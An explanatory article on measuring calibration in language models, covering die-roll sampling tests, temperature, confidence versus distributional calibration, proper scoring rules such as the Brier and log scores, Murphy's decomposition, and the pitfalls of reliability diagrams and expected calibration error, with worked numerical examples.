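# Measuring calibration in language models, and what dice rolls reveal that benchmarks hide

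## What it means for a probability to be calibrated

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. The idea comes from statistics, where the usual example is weather forecasting, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to language models. If a calibrated model gives each of many answers an 80% probability of being correct, about 80% of them are correct. Calibrated probabilities help people decide which of a model's answers to check.

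A model's probabilities are easiest to test on tasks where anyone can work out the correct ones, such as rolling a fair die. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model to roll a six-sided die, ten times each. Both models answered 4 every time. A fair die would show the same face throughout in only about one in ten million sets of ten rolls. Yet in conversation both models gave the correct distribution for such tasks, which for a die is 1/6 for each face. Whether the models seem calibrated therefore depends on whether one examines the probabilities they state or the rolls they produce.

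### How a language model produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, part of a rarer one, a digit, a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

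Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or operator chooses. Separate software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. The cycle then repeats. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The answer to a die-roll request can be a single token, so a researcher can read the model's probability for "4" directly through some providers' interfaces. For GPT-4.1, that probability averaged 0.96.

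Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) point out in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that the model supplies the probabilities, while the randomness comes from the sampling step. A model therefore needs no inner source of randomness to imitate a fair die, only to put a probability of 1/6 on each of six tokens.

Changing the temperature cannot easily fix a model that assigns the wrong probabilities. A temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a lower one concentrates them on the most likely tokens, and a higher one evens them out. On some requests for a random draw, Jang and colleagues measured a gap of more than 14 between the two highest logits of OpenAI's GPT-4o. At $T = 1$, a gap of 14 means odds of about 1.2 million to one. A 70/30 split would require $e^{14/T} = 7/3$, or a temperature of about 16.5, but the interface allowed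 at most 2. Very high temperatures also make every irrelevant token more likely. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tried temperatures from 2.5 to 10 in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. Their models often failed to give a number in the requested format, and the numbers they did give still did not follow the requested distribution.

Developers first train a language model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train it further on requests paired with good responses, and often on rewards for the responses that people or automatic checks prefer. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind that most people use. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) observe in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* that neither stage rewards a model for spreading its outputs as a request specifies, because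 the first rewards prediction of existing text and the second rewards task success, compliance or preferred responses. The two kinds of model can behave very differently. Gu and colleagues asked two versions of the open model OLMo 3 for a random digit from 0 to 9 and read off the token probabilities. The base version gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%, while the version with further training gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%.

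### Confidence in an answer

The definition of calibration that the statistician Philip Dawid gave in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) is still in use. He considered a forecaster who announces each day the probability of rain the next day. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% forecast, and the same match holds for every other probability announced. The definition compares forecasts only with outcomes, so it doesn't require a "true" probability of rain on a particular day, a notion Dawid doubted could be made precise.

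For a system that answers questions, the event in question is that the answer is correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the system's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence that the system attaches to its answer. Among answers given with probability $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct: of 100 answers at 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. This property is confidence calibration.

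Calibration is different from accuracy, and one can improve while the other gets worse. Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers, a five-layer network designed in 1998 and a much more recent one with 110 layers. The newer network classified more images correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence closely matched its accuracy.

Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. Dawid noted that a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain is well calibrated. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every evening is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give an equivalent example for language models in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. A model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time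 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

A model that gives 0.7 to every answer and gets 70 of 100 right is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose another model also gets 70 of 100 right, but gives 0.9 to fifty answers, of which 45 are correct, and 0.5 to the other fifty, of which 25 are correct. It is just as well calibrated and far more useful, because users can see which answers are more likely to be wrong. A model can also separate answers well without being calibrated. If it gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one, it separates them perfectly, but those probabilities are far too high for a model that gets 30 of 100 answers wrong. Researchers often measure separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly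 chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. AUROC is 0.5 for the first model, about 0.74 for the second, and 1 for the third. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, reflects both calibration and separation.

### The spread of outputs

Baldelli and colleagues use "calibration" to mean distributional calibration, the match between a model's output probabilities and a known target distribution. They explicitly distinguish this from a model's uncertainty about what it knows. A researcher can check distributional calibration from the token probabilities, or by sending the same request many times and counting how often each outcome appears. A single reply provides almost no evidence, because "4" is a valid result for a die roll and the fault becomes visible only when 4 appears too often across many replies.

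Two examples show that neither kind of calibration implies the other. Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of sight, and a model has to name the face and state how likely its answer is to be right.

Suppose a model predicts the rolls of a fair die by naming 3 every time and giving that answer a probability of 1/6. Over 600 rolls it is right about 100 times, so its confidence calibration is perfect. If the same model is asked to simulate the die, it might again answer 3 every time. The total variation distance between its distribution and the uniform one, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, would then be 5/6. That is the largest distance possible when every answer is a valid face.

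Another model names the six faces equally often, in no pattern, and gives each answer a probability of 90%. Its answers could replace the rolls of a fair die, but its probabilities are badly calibrated. At 90%, it should be right about 540 times in 600, but it too is right only about 100 times.

With a fair die, a guesser loses nothing by always naming the same face. When the odds are uneven, always naming the most likely outcome gives the most correct guesses. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who always guesses heads is right on 70% of flips, while someone who guesses heads at random 70% of the time and tails the other 30% is right on only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Training that rewards only correct guesses therefore favours a fixed answer. That may be sensible when a model is asked to guess, but it fails when the model is asked to draw outcomes at random, because the draws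 should match the odds. A test's instructions therefore have to make clear whether the model should guess or draw.

### Averages, groups and single questions

Confidence calibration is a weak requirement because its formula pools all questions that received the same confidence, whatever their subject. Suppose a model assigns 0.75 confidence to every answer on a test that is half history and half chemistry. If it gets 90% of the history questions and 60% of the chemistry questions right, its overall accuracy is 75% and it counts as perfectly calibrated, even though it is overconfident by 15 points on chemistry.

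A stricter standard, calibration within each kind of question, can expose uninformative forecasts. In an example from Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014), it rains every second day, and a forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain every evening. The forecasts are calibrated over all days but not over the odd-numbered days, when it always rains. The result of this test depends on which groups someone chooses to check. Multicalibration requires calibration on a large collection of chosen subsets at once, but *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) notes that more than one set of forecasts may meet this requirement, so two forecasters could both pass and still disagree about a particular case.

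Users would like a correct probability for every question, but for ordinary questions no amount of testing can establish this. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, proved a version of this for forecasts of a numerical quantity, in settings where no case occurs twice and the forecaster always gives the same forecast for the same case. If a test that uses a finite set of data sometimes passes such a forecaster, there is always another possible world in which the forecasts are badly wrong case by case and the test passes them at least as often. Intuitively, each case yields only one outcome, so a world in which chance decided each outcome can produce the same records as a world in which every outcome was settled beforehand. In the settled world, the right probabilities were all 0 or 1.

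Asking a language model the same question a thousand times does not remove this difficulty, because it repeats only the model's side of the comparison. The date of a battle stays the same, so all thousand replies are compared with a single outcome.

### Chance and ignorance

What counts as a correct probability for a single question depends on where the uncertainty comes from. Scientific American's *The Problem with Failing to Admit We Don't Know* describes asking people for the probability that a fair coin will land heads. They answer 50–50. When the coin has been flipped and covered, most people pause and then give the same answer, although the result now exists and they just haven't seen it. Before the flip, the uncertainty comes from chance, and specialists call it aleatoric, from the Latin *alea*, for dice. Afterwards, it comes from ignorance, and they call it epistemic, from the Greek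 for knowledge.

The same probability can express either randomness in the outcome or ignorance about the process that produces it, and the two respond differently to evidence. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the example of a coin whose bias you do not know. Before any flips, 50% is a reasonable probability of heads, just as it is for a coin known to be fair. Suppose both coins then land heads ten times in ten flips. The probability of heads on the next flip is still 50% for the fair coin, but it is now much higher for the unfamiliar one. A forecaster who began by treating every possible bias as equally plausible should now give $(r+1)/(n+2)$, a formula that appears in Dawid's 1982 paper, where $r$ is the number of heads in $n$ flips. That comes to 11/12, or about 92%.

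The boundary between chance and ignorance depends partly on what the observer knows. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a physicist who knew exactly how a coin was tossed might predict how it would land, and what looked like chance would turn out to be ignorance. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* argues that a probability for a single case is always relative to some body of information. Someone who believes the world is fully deterministic can still properly give a coin a 50% chance of heads, as long as the determining details are out of reach. Likewise, 1/6 is the right probability for each face of a die for anyone who knows only that the die is fair.

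Most questions people ask a language model have a settled answer, so a confidence of 60% in the date of a battle reflects the model's ignorance, and another model with different training might properly give 95%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense remark that the usual calibration measures treat uncertainty from ignorance and uncertainty from chance alike. In a request about a fair die, chance is the only source of uncertainty. The wording of the request determines the right probability, so a researcher can check the model's number for that one request without pooling it with hundreds of others. This check tests how the model handles chance, but a die alone cannot show how well the model distinguishes battle dates it has learned from those it has not.

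## How the Brier score and the log score reward honest probabilities

Unless the true probabilities are known, as they are for a die roll, researchers can check a forecast only against what happened. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and researchers grade a forecaster by averaging that number over many questions. A badly chosen rule lets forecasters improve their grade by reporting probabilities they do not believe.

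Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather, and that some were tempted into "playing the system". He proposed that they state probabilities and be scored on the squared error. For a yes/no event, let $q$ be the forecast probability, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is $(q-y)^2$, and lower is better. A 0.7 forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for every category, so the error in a rain forecast counts twice, once for "rain" and once for "no rain", and the worst score is 2 instead of 1. A die has six categories, so it needs the original formula.

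The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. The same 0.7 forecast scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't. In *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), the statistician I. J. Good proposed this rule to encourage accurate probability estimates and noted its connection with information theory. Developers minimise the same quantity when they train a base model to predict the next token.

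Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out the property that both rules share. Suppose a forecaster believes the outcomes have probabilities $p$ but announces $q$, and write $S(q,p)$ for the average score that the forecaster should then expect. With lower scores better, the rule is proper if

$$S(p,p) \le S(q,p) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q,$$

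and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $q = p$. Under a proper rule, misreporting never helps. Under a strictly proper one, it always costs something.

Accuracy is a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. It counts a forecast as right if the outcome with the highest forecast probability occurs. For an event with a 70% chance, forecasts of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all have the same expected accuracy, so a forecaster scored on accuracy has no reason to report the honest 0.7.

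### A proof for a yes/no event

Suppose an event has probability $p$ and the forecaster announces $q$. With probability $p$ the event happens and the Brier score is $(1-q)^2$. Otherwise the score is $q^2$. The expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when $q = p$ and positive for every other forecast. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper. The expected log score is $-p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$. Its slope with respect to $q$ is $-p/q + (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is negative below $q = p$ and positive above it, so the minimum is again at $q = p$.

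Absolute error, $|q-y|$, looks just as reasonable and fails. Its expected value is

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + q(1-2p),$$

a straight line in $q$, so the best forecast is at one end of the scale whenever $p$ differs from a half. If the chance of rain is 70%, an honest forecast has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% brings it down to 0.30. A forecaster graded this way should round every probability to 0 or 1. Under the Brier score the same exaggeration raises the expected score from 0.21 to 0.30.

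Many other rules are strictly proper, and they all share a geometry that the Brier score illustrates. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score is $p(1-p)$, which forms an arch when plotted against $p$. The expected score of someone who always announces the same $q$ is a straight line that touches the arch at $p = q$ and lies above it everywhere else. The gap between the line and the arch is the expected penalty added by misreporting, which for the Brier score is $(p-q)^2$. Building on work by McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971), Gneiting and Raftery proved that, apart from technical conditions, every strictly proper rule comes from such an arch and every such arch produces a strictly proper rule. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Savage's paper used scoring rules as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Savage also found that, for a yes/no event,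 the Brier score's squared difference is the only penalty for misreporting, apart from a change of scale, that stays the same when $p$ and $q$ are swapped.

### Scoring a forecast for a die

A forecaster who gives each face of a fair die a probability of 1/6 gets the same score whichever face comes up. The six-category Brier score is $(5/6)^2 + 5 \times (1/6)^2 = 0.833$, and the log score is $\ln 6 = 1.792$. Nobody without advance knowledge of the roll can expect lower scores, even though a perfect score is 0.

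Suppose the forecaster gives 0.5 to one face and 0.1 to each of the others. The Brier score is 0.30 when the favoured face comes up, and 1.10 when any other face does. The average is $(0.30 + 5 \times 1.10)/6 = 0.967$, which is 0.133 worse than the honest forecast. The average log score is $(-\ln 0.5 - 5\ln 0.1)/6 = 2.034$, which is 0.243 worse.

The yes/no proof extends to any number of outcomes and explains both figures. If the true probabilities are $p_1, p_2, \dots$ and the forecast is $q_1, q_2, \dots$, the expected scores are

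$$\text{Brier:}\quad \sum_k (q_k-p_k)^2 \;+\; \Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big)$$

$$\text{Log:}\quad \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} \;-\; \sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

In each line, the last part depends only on the die, and the first part is the penalty for a wrong forecast. For the Brier score, that penalty is the squared distance between the two distributions, here $(1/3)^2 + 5 \times (1/15)^2 = 0.133$. For the log score, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here $\frac{1}{6}\ln\frac{1}{3} + \frac{5}{6}\ln\frac{5}{3} = 0.243$. The divergence is never negative. Since $\ln x \le x - 1$, the sum of $p_k \ln(q_k/p_k)$ is at most the sum of $q_k - p_k$, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

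These are expected penalties, and the worse forecast can score better over a short run of rolls. The lopsided forecaster gets the better Brier score whenever the favoured face appears on more than a third of the rolls, which happens in about 7% of sets of ten. With a die, researchers can avoid this noise by calculating the expected score directly. For most tasks they can't, because the true distribution is available only in simulations, as Ferrer and Ramos (2024) point out in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*. They have to average the scores over a set of test questions instead.

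### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split an average Brier score into three parts. Suppose that among $N$ yes/no forecasts, $n_k$ gave the probability $f_k$, and the predicted event happened in a fraction $o_k$ of those cases. The average score for this group is $o_k(1-f_k)^2 + (1-o_k)f_k^2$. This is the expression from the proof with $o_k$ in place of $p$, so it equals $(f_k-o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$.

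The next step is to average over all the groups. Let $\bar{o}$ be the fraction of all the events that happened, or the base rate. The average of $o_k$ is $\bar{o}$, and the average of $o_k^2$ is $\bar{o}^2$ plus the variance of the $o_k$. The average of $o_k(1-o_k)$ is therefore $\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$ minus that variance, which gives

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

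Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is highest when half the events happen.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.8, and 60 are right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.4, and 40 are right. The base rate is 0.5. Reliability is $\frac{1}{2}(0.2)^2 + \frac{1}{2}(0)^2 = 0.02$, resolution is $\frac{1}{2}(0.1)^2 + \frac{1}{2}(0.1)^2 = 0.01$, and uncertainty is 0.25. The Brier score is $0.02 - 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26$, which is worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by giving every answer a confidence of 0.5.

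The model's confidence does contain information, since the answers it gave 0.8 were right more often. Replacing every 0.8 with 0.6 would lower the score to 0.24. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses such replacements to define reliability as the improvement from recalibrating the forecasts (0.26 − 0.24) and resolution as the advantage of the recalibrated forecasts over the constant one (0.25 − 0.24). Zhu and Ebert note in their guidance on checking weather forecasts that a statistical correction can repair poor reliability but cannot improve resolution.

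The three models from the discussion of calibration and separation, each with 70 of 100 answers right, have these scores:

| Confidence given | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 to fifty answers, 0.5 to fifty | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 to right answers, 0.98 to wrong ones | 0.288 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.288 |

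The last model has the worst score despite its perfect separation. After recalibration its score would be 0.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to every proper score. For the log score, Kullback–Leibler divergences replace the squared differences, and the score in the 200-question example is $0.052 - 0.020 + 0.693 = 0.725$, again worse than the 0.693 for always saying 0.5.

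The split is informative only if many forecasts share the same value. If all 200 confidences were different, each group would contain one answer, every $o_k$ would be 0 or 1, and the resolution would look perfect. Ferrer and Ramos make this objection to calculating the terms directly from test data. Researchers therefore have to group similar confidences or fit a smooth correction, and the terms then depend on how they do it.

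### Scores from different questions

A raw Brier score includes the uncertainty term, so it partly measures how difficult the questions are. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions on an easy test correctly and gives every answer the same confidence, 0.9. Its score is 0.09, much better than the 0.17 of the second model in the table, although the new model's confidence doesn't help anyone find its mistakes. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same situations.

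A partial remedy is to divide the score by that of a constant forecast at the base rate. For the 200 questions, this gives 0.26/0.25 = 1.04, and a value above 1 means the forecasts did worse than the constant one. Meteorologists often report one minus this ratio, here −0.04, as a skill score. Skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is, because taking the ratio can let a forecaster gain by misreporting. Gneiting and Raftery note that Murphy showed this gain becomes negligible for the Brier skill score as the number of forecasts grows.

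Giving two language models the same questions is not enough to make their scores comparable, because each model's confidence refers to the correctness of its own answer. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, argue that comparing the confidence scores of two models with different answers is like testing them on two different datasets. For example, a model that gets 1 answer in 100 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.01, has a confidence Brier score of 0.0099. A model that gets 80 in 100 right at a confidence of 0.8 scores 0.16. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a far better score even though it is nearly useless.

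### Confident errors

The Brier and log scores differ most on confident mistakes. A wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence receives a penalty of 0.81 under the yes/no Brier score and 2.30 under the log score. At 0.99 confidence the penalties are 0.98 and 4.61, and at 0.999 they are 0.998 and 6.91. At full confidence the Brier penalty reaches its maximum of 1, while the log penalty is infinite.

The log score also penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. Stating 0.99 for an event with a 50% chance adds 1.61 to the expected score, but stating 0.5 for an event with a 99% chance adds only 0.64. Under the Brier score, each of these mistakes adds 0.24.

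The scores differ because they represent different mixes of decisions. Suppose someone takes a precaution whenever the forecast probability of trouble is above a threshold $t$. A needless precaution brings a loss of $t$, and trouble without a precaution brings a loss of $1-t$. Averaging the loss evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives half the Brier score. Weighting each threshold by $1/(t(1-t))$, which grows without limit towards 0 and 1, gives the log score. Gneiting and Raftery trace this way of building proper scores to Mark Schervish's 1989 work. The log score therefore gives much more weight to people who need to act on very small risks, and Ferrer and Ramos recommend it for high-stakes uses.

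The choice between the Brier score and the log score can change which system ranks higher. Estienne and colleagues tested two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The larger network, about 100 times the size of the other, made fewer errors but was overconfident. When they divided each score by that of a constant forecast, the larger network had the better Brier score (0.124 against 0.132) but the worse log score (0.153 against 0.122).

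Language models may well state a confidence of "100%", and a single wrong answer at that level makes the average log score infinite, however good the other answers are. Decision Science News describes a remedy from Robert Winkler's 1971 experiments with human forecasters, which treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. This caps the penalty for an error at 6.9, but the scoring rule is no longer strictly proper, because a forecaster gains nothing by distinguishing a risk of one in ten thousand from one in a million.

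### The case for judging models by proper scores

Many machine-learning papers report accuracy and calibration separately. Ferrer and Ramos object that this leaves no way to choose between two systems when one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. They would judge probabilities by a proper score alone, since it measures the loss from decisions made with those probabilities. In a simulation with 100,000 cases, they compared a perfectly calibrated classifier with one they made overconfident but gave less noisy data. The two had the same log score, but the overconfident one had the better Brier score, so choosing by calibration would have picked the classifier with the worse Brier score.

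This argument is convincing for choosing between systems. It is weaker for checking whether a model is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, because a good overall score can come from easy questions or strong separation. Ferrer and Ramos still recommend calibration measures for helping developers find faults they can fix. They propose calibration loss, the improvement in a proper score after recalibration, preferably with a correction fitted on separate data. Estienne and colleagues report a large calibration loss for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. When it sorted news articles by topic, recalibration cut its log score from 0.81 to 0.54 of the constant forecast's, a reduction of about a third. The correction also halved the error rate by shifting probability between topics. Expected calibration error, the most common measure, instead averages the absolute gaps between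 confidence and accuracy, and Ferrer and Ramos show that no proper score penalizes misreporting by the absolute gap.

Estienne and colleagues extend the argument to systems that give one answer and a confidence, as language models usually do. Their ECUAS metrics assume that a user will either accept the answer or reject it. Accepting a wrong answer costs 1, accepting a right one costs nothing, and rejecting any answer costs a fixed amount $\gamma$. The user should accept whenever the model's stated chance of error is no more than $\gamma$. Since different users have different values of $\gamma$, the metrics average the cost over all of them, and a parameter $n$ sets the weights. When the number of possible answers is very large, the costs for an answer with confidence $c$ are:

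| Version | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| $n=1$ | $(1-c)^2$ | $1 + c^2$ |
| $n=0$ | $1-c$ | $1-c-\ln(1-c)$ |

The $n=1$ version is the Brier score of the confidence plus the error rate. It gives the model with 1 right answer in 100 a penalty of almost exactly 1 and the model with 80 right a penalty of 0.36, so the more accurate model ranks higher. Like the log score, the $n=0$ version sets no upper limit on the penalty for a confident error, and Estienne and colleagues recommend it where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

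They tried both versions on 455 trivia questions, checking the models' answers by hand because the automatic marking was often wrong. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, they compared the probabilities the model stated with the token probability of its whole answer. The stated probabilities had a lower expected calibration error (0.049 against 0.066) and a slightly lower $n=1$ loss (0.113 against 0.121), but their $n=0$ loss was more than twice as high (0.503 against 0.213). The model got only about 6% of the questions wrong, so the size of that gap depends heavily on how confident it was in fewer than thirty wrong answers.

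## Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A proper score summarizes a model's probabilities in one number, but a developer who wants to correct them also needs to know at which confidence levels they are too high or too low. A reliability diagram plots this. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace the diagram to tables that meteorologists compiled around 1920. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single number, and most of its faults come from how researchers group the answers.

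### Drawing the diagram

Suppose a model answers 20 questions and gives a confidence with each answer. We divide the confidence scale into bins (here, five of equal width), then calculate the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin. No answer in this example has a confidence of 0.2 or less, so the lowest bin is empty.

| Bin | Confidences of right answers | Confidences of wrong answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
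|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.25, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.50, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.65, 0.75 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.85, 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.15 |

Each bin then becomes a point, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical one. With enough answers, a perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the model was overconfident, or right less often than its confidence implied, and a point above it means the model was underconfident. Here the points rise less steeply than the diagonal, from above it at 0.3 to below it at 0.9, as they do when a model's confidences are too extreme at both ends.

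Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at the bin's average confidence rather than its midpoint, which can mislead when the answers cluster on one side. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, so many researchers add a histogram of the confidences. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, plots separate histograms for right and wrong answers, so readers can also see how well confidence separates the two.

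### The formula and its variants

If bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

For the 20 answers this is $0.2 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.14$. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so an ECE of 0.14 could come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture. It also gives little weight to errors in small probabilities. In an example from Lane, a model gives a probability of 0.001 to things that are true 1% of the time. The model is wrong by a factor of ten, but the gap is only 0.009.

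The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.20. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. It is very unstable in small samples. With ten bins instead of five, the maximum for the same 20 answers rises to 0.65, because one bin then contains only a single correct answer with a confidence of 0.35.

The root-mean-square version averages the squared gaps and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. In the example it is $\sqrt{0.025} = 0.158$, and its square corresponds to the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition. Lane cites tests on synthetic data in which the squared version missed fewer cases of miscalibration than ECE. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of very difficult questions written by experts, uses the root-mean-square version.

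Developers of leading models seldom publish any of these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The 2023 technical report for GPT-4 did include a binned reliability diagram.

### A perfect ECE without useful confidence

A constant forecast can be calibrated without being useful, so a developer can bring ECE close to zero by making a model report its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. Suppose a model assigns 0.95 confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.55 to another 50, of which 25 are right. Its ECE is 0.05. If it assigned 0.70 to all 100 answers, its ECE would fall to 0, but its Brier score would worsen from 0.1725 to 0.21. Finer bins do not fix this problem. The only protection is to report a proper score or a measure of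 separation alongside ECE.

### The number and edges of the bins

The example's ECE of 0.14 depends on using five bins. With one bin it would be 0.06, with two 0.095, and with ten 0.21. Splitting a bin never lowers ECE and can raise it, because errors of opposite sign cancel when they share a bin.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives 0.82 confidence to fifty answers and gets 45 right, then gives 0.88 to another fifty and gets 40 right. The first confidence is 0.08 too low and the second is 0.08 too high. In a bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the gap is zero. Errors can also cancel between subjects when the confidence is identical, and finer bins don't reveal those errors.

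Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that the cancellation can hide a large error. For any fixed set of bins and a model whose confidences vary continuously, the data could be distributed so that the binned error is 0 and the true root-mean-square error is at least 0.49. They also tested an image classifier that was right 64.3% of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. After recalibrating it, they measured its calibration error on 25,000 images. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used, and at least twice that with more bins.

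Reliability diagrams are also sensitive to the number of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted one summer's daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 bins. The three diagrams looked drastically different, and one had a sharp spike caused by a bin with few forecasts.

Tiny changes in confidence can also move answers across a bin edge. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.50 and is right half the time, so its ECE is 0. If its confidence rises to 0.51 on the right answers and falls to 0.49 on the wrong ones, a bin edge at 0.5 separates the two groups, and ECE rises to 0.49. In a less extreme example from Błasiok and Nakkiran, changing each confidence by at most 0.05 raised the ECE with 20 bins from 0.06 to 0.31.

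Whether that jump is a fault depends on what ECE is used for. Anyone who learned that 0.51 always meant "right" could exploit the difference, so in one sense the model's probabilities are far from the truth. But a user who takes both numbers to mean "about even" is hardly misled. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, 2024) offers some reassurance about ordinary use, reporting that binned ECE stayed close to a smoothed version without such jumps on trained image classifiers.

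### Upward bias in small samples

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster almost never has an ECE of zero. If it gives ten answers a confidence of 0.5, the chance that exactly five are right is only 25%. The expected gap between accuracy and confidence is

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{10} |k-5| \binom{10}{k}\frac{1}{2^{10}} = 0.123.$$

Since ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, these chance gaps add up across bins instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated model whose 100 answers fall evenly into ten bins has an expected ECE of about 0.10. With 1,000 answers it is about 0.03, and with 10,000 about 0.01. A model tested on a small benchmark will therefore look worse than an equally well-calibrated model tested on a large one.

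For example, if the model had been perfectly calibrated, its expected ECE on the 20 answers in the table, with the same confidences and five bins, would have been about 0.15, slightly more than the 0.14 it got. The data therefore give no reason to think that the model was miscalibrated, even though its confidences looked too extreme in the diagram.

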